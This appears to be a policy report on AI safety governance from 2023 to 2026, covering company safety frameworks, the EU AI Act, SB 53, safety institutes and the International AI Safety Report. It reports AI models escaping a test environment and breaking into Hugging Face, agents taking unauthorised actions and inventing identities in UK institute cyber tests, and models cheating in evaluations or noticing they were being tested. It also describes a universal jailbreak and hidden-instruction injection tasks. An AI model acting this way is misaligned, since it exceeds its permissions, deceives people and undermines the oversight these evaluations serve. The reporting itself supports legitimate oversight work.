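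Earlier pledges had a similarly mixed record. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (2025) graded 16 companies on promises they made to the Biden administration starting in July 2023. The six members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry association for frontier AI safety, all scored at least 66%, while the other ten averaged about 41%. Voluntary pledges seem to work best on companies that were already organised around safety, which probably need the pledges least.

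### How companies rewrote their frameworks

Anthropic published the first framework, its Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023. METR's *Published company policies* dates version 3.0 to February 2026 and lists four updates since. Version 3.0 removed Anthropic's commitment to pause on its own if its safeguards fell short. According to the Future of Life Institute, the company now promises only to consider a pause, depending on what competitors do.

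OpenAI's updated Preparedness Framework also lets the company adjust its requirements if a rival releases a risky model without comparable safeguards, and OpenAI's leaders can overrule its internal safety advisers. The institute's reviewers found that Google DeepMind and Meta had also retreated from their pause commitments.

Companies have a serious argument for such clauses. If one developer stops and the others carry on, the dangerous capability will still be developed, and the more careful company will have less influence over it. The Frontier Model Forum has warned that fixed thresholds could put a company at a disadvantage against less cautious rivals. But these clauses make each company's standards depend on those of its rivals, so if one company lowers its standards, the rest may follow. The Seoul text makes no exception based on what competitors do.

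Some thresholds also became vaguer. Google DeepMind's second framework had a threshold for models that could substantially speed up AI research, for example to twice the 2020–2024 rate. The third version compares the pace only with "historical rates". xAI changed "would" to "may" in many places and dropped a firm promise to let outside teams test its safeguards.

The frameworks improved in other respects. Google DeepMind extended its framework to cover manipulation, misalignment (an AI system pursuing goals its developers did not intend) and models used inside the company. Meta described its threat scenarios more fully, and Anthropic added outside reviews of its risk reports. But the promise to stop, the strongest part of the Seoul text, has become weaker.

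Anthropic explained its change at length, as the Seoul commitments require when a company alters its approach. Stelling and colleagues contrasted this with the revisions by xAI and Google DeepMind, which the companies did not clearly justify.

### The New Delhi pledges

Companies made new promises at the February 2026 summit, but none about thresholds. India's technology minister, Ashwini Vaishnaw, announced the New Delhi Frontier AI Impact Commitments on 19 February, according to IANS's *India unveils New Delhi Frontier AI Commitments to include Global South* (2026). Leading international developers and Indian companies voluntarily committed to share insights from anonymised data on how people use AI, and to improve the testing of models in different languages and for local uses, according to The Free Press Journal's *Union Minister Ashwini Vaishnaw Announces 'New Delhi Frontier AI Commitments'*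 (2026).

Better tests in Hindi or Swahili would help people whom English-language testing overlooks, and they could reveal safeguards that fail in other languages. But Fortune overstated the two pledges by calling them "safety commitments", because neither requires a company to hold back a model, and neither closes the gaps in the Seoul frameworks.

### The EU AI Act

European law covers much of what companies promised at Seoul and adds a regulator. The AI Act places extra duties on providers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk", a category that by default includes any model trained with more than 10^25 computing operations. Providers must evaluate these models, protect them against theft, reduce the risks and report serious incidents.

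A code of practice, completed by independent experts in July 2025, explains how to meet these duties. Signing is voluntary, but it is a recognised way to show compliance with the Act. Signatories define measurable risk tiers for a model, including at least one it has not yet reached, and go ahead with the model only if they judge its risks acceptable. They must also give the regulator a safety framework. As a signatory, Mistral must therefore give the regulator one, although it never published the framework it promised in Seoul.

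Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Mistral signed the code, according to the Future of Life Institute. xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security. Meta refused to sign, but the Act's duties still apply to it.

| | Seoul commitments | EU AI Act and code | California's SB 53 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thresholds | Companies set their own | Companies set measurable risk tiers | Companies describe their own |
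| Safety framework | Publish it | Give it to the AI Office | Publish it and comply with it |
| Serious incidents | No reporting deadline | Report within 2 to 15 days | Report within 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in danger |
| Enforcement | None | The European Commission's AI Office | California's attorney general |
| Maximum fine | None | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | $1 million per violation |

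The AI Office has been able to enforce the rules on general-purpose models since 2 August 2026. It can inspect models, restrict their sale and impose fines, according to *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026). *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* (Gao, 2026) adds that the office can demand documents and order a company to fix problems, and that it has opened channels for public complaints and whistleblowers.

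An incident in July had shown why such powers might matter. OpenAI confirmed that two of its models had left their test environment and broken into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. Brando Benifei, who helped steer the Act through the European Parliament, complained that the EU had learned of this from a company blog post. OpenAI had told the Future of Life Institute that it had no written requirement to notify any outside body of such incidents.

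Enforcement has started, but the unit that evaluates models has only 36 staff, according to *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026). The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, three weeks after it gained its powers (Mätzler, *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*). By October, the Commission faced criticism at home over the pace and resourcing of enforcement, according to *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112* (Uuk, 2026).

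### The law's own delays

It took more than five years to get from the proposal to these powers.

| Date | Step |
|---|---|
| April 2021 | The European Commission proposes the Act |
| December 2023 | Negotiators agree on the main points |
| August 2024 | The Act enters into force |
| August 2025 | Duties on general-purpose models begin |
| August 2026 | The AI Office can enforce those duties |
| December 2027 | Rules for stand-alone high-risk systems begin (originally August 2026) |
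| August 2028 | Rules for high-risk AI inside regulated products begin (originally August 2027) |

The 2021 proposal had no specific duties for general-purpose models. Legislators added them during the negotiations, as systems like ChatGPT came into wide use. The power to enforce those duties starts a year after the duties themselves, which is about as long as the gap between the Paris and New Delhi summits.

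The last two dates in the table come from a package of amendments in 2026, which postponed the EU's rules for high-risk systems by 16 and 12 months. These are systems used in sensitive areas such as hiring or credit. National governments were late too. Gao reports that by March 2026, seven months after the deadline, only eight of the 27 member states had told the Commission who their contact point for enforcement was.

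A voluntary pledge is much faster than binding law. The Seoul companies had less than nine months to publish their frameworks, and at least half of them eventually did. But speed is less of an advantage if a company can weaken its pledge just as quickly, whereas a regulator with 36 evaluators can at least demand answers from companies.

### Did the summits act as a ratchet?

Defenders of the summits often describe them as a ratchet, in which each small agreement is hard to reverse and sets the minimum for the next. Safety frameworks are the best test of this idea, because they began as voluntary documents and now appear in law on two continents.

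The EU code requires safety frameworks, and so does SB 53, a California law that Governor Gavin Newsom signed in September 2025. Under SB 53, large frontier developers must write, publish and comply with a framework that describes their thresholds for catastrophic risk. In this respect, a voluntary practice became a legal duty. METR's comparison sets passages from the code and the California law beside the companies' own policies, and they are clearly similar.

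It is less clear that the summits caused this. METR proposed the idea in 2023, and Anthropic adopted it that September, before Bletchley. EU negotiators had agreed on duties for the most capable models by December 2023. California's legislature had a stricter bill before it in February 2024, which would also have required written safety protocols, though Newsom vetoed it that September. Legislators in both places were already working on such rules when the companies met in Seoul in May 2024.

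The summits probably mattered more for spreading the practice. Before Bletchley, the British government asked leading companies to publish their safety policies and released *Emerging processes for frontier AI safety* alongside the request. METR's first comparison of such policies, in August 2024, covered three companies' policies, and its December 2025 version covered twelve. Companies such as Naver and G42 had little reason to write one because of California's law. The Seoul deadline is the most likely explanation for many of the additions, and it gave the people drafting the EU code more examples to work from. The EU code and the California law would probably have been written without the summits, but fewer companies would already have had a framework.

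The claim that agreements are hard to reverse has less support. Four leading companies weakened their promises to pause, and later summit declarations did not take up the Seoul thresholds. Binding law has been more durable. The EU postponed its rules for high-risk systems but enforced those for general-purpose models on schedule. Companies also published fuller frameworks as those deadlines approached, according to the Future of Life Institute.

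Even so, SB 53 mostly requires a company to follow its own framework. A developer can loosen a threshold by rewriting that framework, as long as it publishes the new version and its reasons. Stelling and colleagues note that it remains legally unclear what would count as a violation. The EU code goes further by setting a condition that companies must meet before going ahead at all, but the company first judges whether a risk is acceptable, and the AI Office has to be able to challenge that judgement.

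## Safety institutes and scientific reports that work between summits

A company's judgement that its model is safe is easier to trust if outsiders can test the model. AI safety institutes do this testing for governments. Defenders of the summits consider the institutes, along with a scientific report, the summits' most lasting product. The institutes work much faster than the summits, but they see only what companies allow and look for what governments choose.

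### How an institute tests a model

An institute needs the developer's agreement before it can test a model. In the United States, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Commerce Department, tests models before and after release under voluntary agreements with developers. By May 2026 it had completed more than 40 evaluations, some on unreleased models, according to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*. The UK AI Security Institute, which began work in November 2023, the month of the Bletchley summit, also depends on voluntary cooperation.

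The public version of a model refuses many dangerous requests, so testing it shows how good the safeguards are but not what the model could do without them. Developers therefore often give CAISI versions with reduced or no safeguards, and British testers have had similar access. Anthropic said in September 2025 that government researchers received its systems at several stages of development, along with non-public configurations and internal security information (Ticong, 2026, *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing*). The testers report their findings to the company, which can still change its safeguards before launch.

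One such evaluation was of Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic announced on 7 April 2026. The UK AI Security Institute's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* describes two kinds of test. In one kind, called "capture the flag" challenges, a model has to break into a system and retrieve a hidden piece of text. Mythos Preview succeeded on 73% of the expert-level challenges. No model could complete any of these before April 2025.

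The second test, "The Last Ones", simulated an attack on a company network. It has 32 steps, from scouting the network to taking it over, and the institute estimates that a human would need 20 hours. Mythos Preview was the first model to finish it, in 3 of 10 attempts, and averaged 22 steps across all attempts. The next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16. Mythos Preview failed a different simulation, "Cooling Tower", which models an attack on an industrial control system.

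The institute concluded that the model could attack small, weakly defended company networks once it had access. The institute could not tell whether the model would succeed against well-defended ones, because the simulation had no active defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms.

The institute did not say when it ran these tests or how long they took, but its work on OpenAI's GPT-5.5 gives some idea of its speed. Researchers needed six hours to develop a "universal jailbreak" that got past the model's safeguards on every malicious cyber request OpenAI supplied, according to The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests*. Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation* reports that OpenAI then updated the safeguards, but a configuration problem kept the institute from checking whether the final version worked.

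Test results also go out of date quickly. In May, about a month after the first results, the institute tested a newer version of Mythos Preview. *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests* (Shah, 2026) reports that this version finished The Last Ones in 6 of 10 attempts and Cooling Tower in 3 of 10. An institute can repeat a test that quickly, but a summit could not have responded for another year.

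Neither the British institute nor CAISI has the power to stop a release. The US government used export controls when it took models off the market. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on 9 June 2026. Three days later the government barred foreign nationals from using them, after learning that Amazon researchers had found a way around Fable 5's safeguards. Anthropic could not check users' nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for everyone, according to its *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). The company trained a new filter that blocks the technique in over 99% of cases. CAISI tested the old and new safeguards and, by Anthropic's account, found both extremely strong. The government lifted the controls on 30 June.

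### The American position in 2026

The Trump administration kept the testing programme it inherited from President Biden but shifted its emphasis to national security. On 5 May 2026 CAISI announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. It had also renegotiated its 2024 agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI to fit the administration's priorities, according to MeriTalk's *CAISI Enters Security Testing Agreements With Google, Microsoft, and xAI*. The agreements allow testing in classified settings, and officials from across government can take part.

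President Trump was due to sign an executive order on advanced AI on 21 May, but held off because of concerns that it would harm American competitiveness. He signed a similar one on 2 June, according to Crowell & Moring's *Executive Order Creates Voluntary Regulatory Regime of Frontier AI Models* (2026). The Treasury, the National Security Agency and the government's cybersecurity agency were to develop benchmarks for deciding which models count as frontier, as Roll Call's *Executive order sets voluntary cyber reviews for advanced AI* (2026) reports.

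Developers can then give the government access to those models for up to 30 days before releasing them to "trusted partners", a first group of users that the company and the government choose together. Because 30 days is only a maximum, a company could offer a week or no access at all. Taft's *President Trump Signs Executive Order Seeking Government Review of AI Models* notes that the benchmarking is classified and that the order explicitly creates no licensing requirement.

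The White House said on 3 August that it had finalised the voluntary AI testing framework, but it did not disclose the document, the metrics or the start date (Wang, 2026, *White House finalizes voluntary AI testing framework, keeps details under wraps*). CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026) reported that it was still unpublished in September. Without the framework, other governments cannot tell what American testing covers or rely on it in place of their own, although officials have good reasons to keep some cyberattack tests secret.

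### The institute network

The leaders' meeting in Seoul produced a statement of intent to cooperate on AI safety science. Six months later, on 21 November 2024, institutes and government offices from ten members launched the International Network of AI Safety Institutes in San Francisco, according to the network's mission statement (2024). The members are Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the UK and the US.

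China does not belong to the network. Its counterpart, the China AI Safety and Development Association, is a coalition of Chinese universities and research institutes that appeared around the time of the Paris summit in February 2025. It has mainly represented China in international discussions and has no authority over companies. Network members can still test many Chinese models without asking for access, because the developers publish the weights. The UK AI Security Institute's *Updates on AISI's work* lists a joint British and American assessment of China's Kimi K3 in July 2026. The institute also found that two other Chinese models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, matched the cyber abilities of leading closed models released four to seven months earlier.

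The International Network of AI Safety Institutes has published three joint testing exercises. The US, the UK and Singapore led the first, a proof of concept for the San Francisco meeting, according to the network's *Improving International Testing of Foundation Models*. The second tested how well models follow safety rules in different languages. Singapore, Japan and the UK led it, according to *Improving international testing of foundation AI models* (2025), from Australia's Department of Industry, Science and Resources.

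The third, published in July 2025, dealt with AI agents, models that use tools to carry out tasks. *International Joint Testing Exercise* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) describes how the institutes gave two models tasks involving fraud or leaks of sensitive information, in English and eight other languages. Some tasks were openly malicious. Others looked harmless, but the agent would come across a hidden instruction, such as one to send the user's money to a third party. Two other models judged the agents' behaviour, and human annotators checked their verdicts.

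The larger agent passed about 46% of tasks on average across the languages, and the smaller one about 23%. The best results in the earlier exercise, which used conversations, were around 99%. The scores were low partly because an agent also failed if it refused a harmless task or could not complete it. The AI judges disagreed with the humans in 15% to 41% of cases, depending on the judge and the language, and tended to be more lenient. They were least reliable in Telugu, Hindi and Kiswahili. In a few cases an agent seemed to notice that it was in a simulation, which makes those results a poor guide to its behaviour in real use.

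These findings are useful to anyone who designs tests, as intended. The report does not name the models, and its results were not meant to be used to decide whether a product was safe to sell.

Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues (2026), in *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?*, found that the institutes that led each of the network's exercises also ran the models. Kenya, the only African member, wrote ten new fraud tasks for the third exercise, but Singapore ran them. Adan and colleagues found no record of Kenya or Canada running a model in any exercise, and they cannot tell whether the two countries chose this role. A country that has never run the tests may struggle to check a model by itself when something goes wrong.

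Joint work has been slow compared with AI progress. Adan and colleagues counted only three joint exercises 16 months after the third. The network completed its first best-practice guidance in July 2026, 20 months after the network launched, according to the UK AI Security Institute's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026). The guidance advises outside evaluators on choosing benchmarks, drawing out a model's full abilities, and making results comparable.

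### Why "safety" disappeared from the names

Within a year, the two leading institutes and the network had all dropped the word "safety" from their names. The British institute became the AI Security Institute on 14 February 2025. Ministers said it would focus on serious threats such as weapons, cyberattacks and crime, not bias or free speech. The American institute became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in June 2025, when Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick complained that others had used safety as a pretext for censorship and regulation.

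The network also dropped "safety" from its name in December 2025, becoming the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. The UK became its coordinator at the same time. The UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward* attributes the new name to long-term priorities and the pace of AI development. Hersey and Yoo (2025), in *Global AI safety network latest to drop 'safety' from name*, also report a "re-focus" of priorities. The official explanation does not mention Washington, but a name about measurement is easier for the Trump administration to accept than one about safety.

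### How durable the institutes are

In July 2026 the network still had the ten members it launched with, although the American government had changed and rejected much of what its predecessor agreed at the summits. The institutes also work together in smaller groups. In 2026 the British institute announced an agreement with its Australian counterpart, and the UK issued a joint statement with Germany. This continued cooperation supports the defenders' view that technical bodies can survive a change of political mood, which the summits' safety agenda did not.

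But membership can mean little in practice. The US helped lead the pilot but is not listed among the participants in the third exercise, though the testers used its software for one of the cybersecurity benchmarks. And the most capable models come from a few American companies that can refuse to share them.

In September 2026, Anthropic declined to give the British institute Claude Mythos 5.1 before release. Ticong, citing the Financial Times, reports that the decision caused concern in the British government. Two weeks later, Kelly (2026) reported in *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* that the institute might get no access to either company's new models. The institute still published tests of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on 28 September, so the relationship did not collapse. However, tests after release come too late to change what a company launches.

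An accident at the UK AI Security Institute may have influenced the decision on Mythos 5.1, though nobody has publicly confirmed a link. That summer the institute ran cyber tests with internet access switched on and the developers' cyber safeguards switched off. In 10 of 122 runs, agents took 19 unauthorised actions, and Ticong reports that all but two of these involved Mythos 5. In one run, an agent submitted harmful code to a public software project and made up identities to win over a maintainer, but a human rejected the code. The institute stopped the runs within an hour of the alert and later tightened its security. Anthropic acknowledged failures in security controls and in the model's behaviour, and paused some outside cyber evaluations.

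In June, after the export controls, Anthropic promised American agencies expanded early access to its most advanced models, staff to work alongside the testers, and computing power. A government that can take a model off the market has much more influence over a developer than a foreign institute that relies on goodwill. The network shares methods with its other members but does not give them access to the models.

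### How the Safety Report is made

The other lasting product of Bletchley is the International AI Safety Report, which sums up the scientific evidence on what advanced AI can do, what risks it poses and how to reduce them. Governments at the summit commissioned it from Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian computer scientist and Turing Award winner. About 100 independent experts write each full edition. An advisory panel nominated by some 30 countries, the EU, the UN and the OECD comments on drafts, but Bengio and the writers have the final say. The UK AI Security Institute coordinates the work.

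| Publication | Date | Subject | Days before the next summit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interim report | 17 May 2024 | Capabilities, risks and safeguards | 4 |
| First full edition | 29 January 2025 | The same, in more depth | 12 |
| First Key Update | 15 October 2025 | New capabilities and what they mean for risk | 124 |
| Second Key Update | 25 November 2025 | Safeguards and risk management | 83 |
| Second full edition | 3 February 2026 | Emerging risks from the most capable models | 13 |

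The full editions come out just before a summit, when leaders are paying the most attention but diplomats have almost finished negotiating. Eight days after the first edition appeared, EU governments had already approved the Paris text, and a nearly final draft of the New Delhi declaration is dated a week after the second. If the report influenced either text, it probably did so through its earlier drafts, which governments saw.

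The first edition had an evidence cut-off of 5 December 2024, 55 days before publication. Fifteen days after the cut-off, OpenAI announced that its o3 model had scored far higher than earlier models on hard tests of programming and reasoning. Bengio added a note about these results. The second edition also had a lag of about two months.

A 55-day delay is short for a scientific assessment that governments review. The year between full editions matters more, because the tasks that AI agents can manage become three to eight times longer in a year at the UN panel's doubling times. The Key Updates, short reports on recent developments, were a sensible response, though both came out in the last four months before the next full edition.

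The February 2026 edition said that fully automated cyberattacks remained difficult because AI systems could not yet carry out long, multi-stage tasks. In April, Mythos Preview completed all 32 steps of the British institute's simulated attack. The simulation was easier than attacking a defended network, so the finding may still hold for well-protected targets, but the reason given for it had become much weaker.

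The January 2025 edition also warned that most tests of AI models are spot checks, which can miss dangers and misjudge abilities because test conditions differ from real use. That finding still holds. The agents that noticed they were in a simulation are one example, and in the summer of 2026 the British institute reported two more: models cheated in all of its cyber capability evaluations, and raising the usual limit on computing power changed how capable they appeared.

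The US supported the report's 2025 edition. American officials commented on drafts of the February 2026 edition but declined to back the final text, as Bengio confirmed to TIME. The writers decide the content, so this did not change it, but the absence of the country with the leading AI companies weakened the report's standing as a shared starting point for governments.

### The UN's scientific panel

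The UN now has its own scientific body on AI, the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI. The General Assembly created it in August 2025 and appointed its 40 members in February 2026 by 117 votes to two, with the US and Paraguay against. Members come from every region, serve for three years and speak for themselves rather than their governments. The panel published its first report in July 2026 for the UN's Global Dialogue in Geneva.

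The panel has a broader mandate than the Safety Report, covering the opportunities and social effects of AI as well as the risks, and it answers to all 193 UN member states. The Safety Report has more than twice as many contributors and concentrates on the most capable models, so it can go into more technical detail.

The UN panel's mandate requires it to be relevant to policy without prescribing any, and the Safety Report follows the same principle. This makes it easier for governments that disagree about regulation to accept the evidence. It also means that neither report defines how much risk is too much, which the summits left unsettled.

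Both reports describe the same difficulty, which the Safety Report calls the "evidence dilemma". Governments that act early rely on weak evidence and may impose useless or harmful measures, but if they wait for strong evidence, the damage may already have happened.

Governments faced both halves of this problem within a few months in 2026. A government that relied on the February edition's finding about cyberattacks would have been unprepared by April. In June, the US acted within three days of a release and cut off two models for more than two weeks. Anthropic's own tests suggested that the government had overreacted, because several weaker models could find the same software flaws. Anthropic had an interest in that conclusion, but CAISI's test results for the safeguards were also favourable. If officials had seen the Amazon findings during pre-launch testing, they could have settled the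 question without taking a product away from its users.
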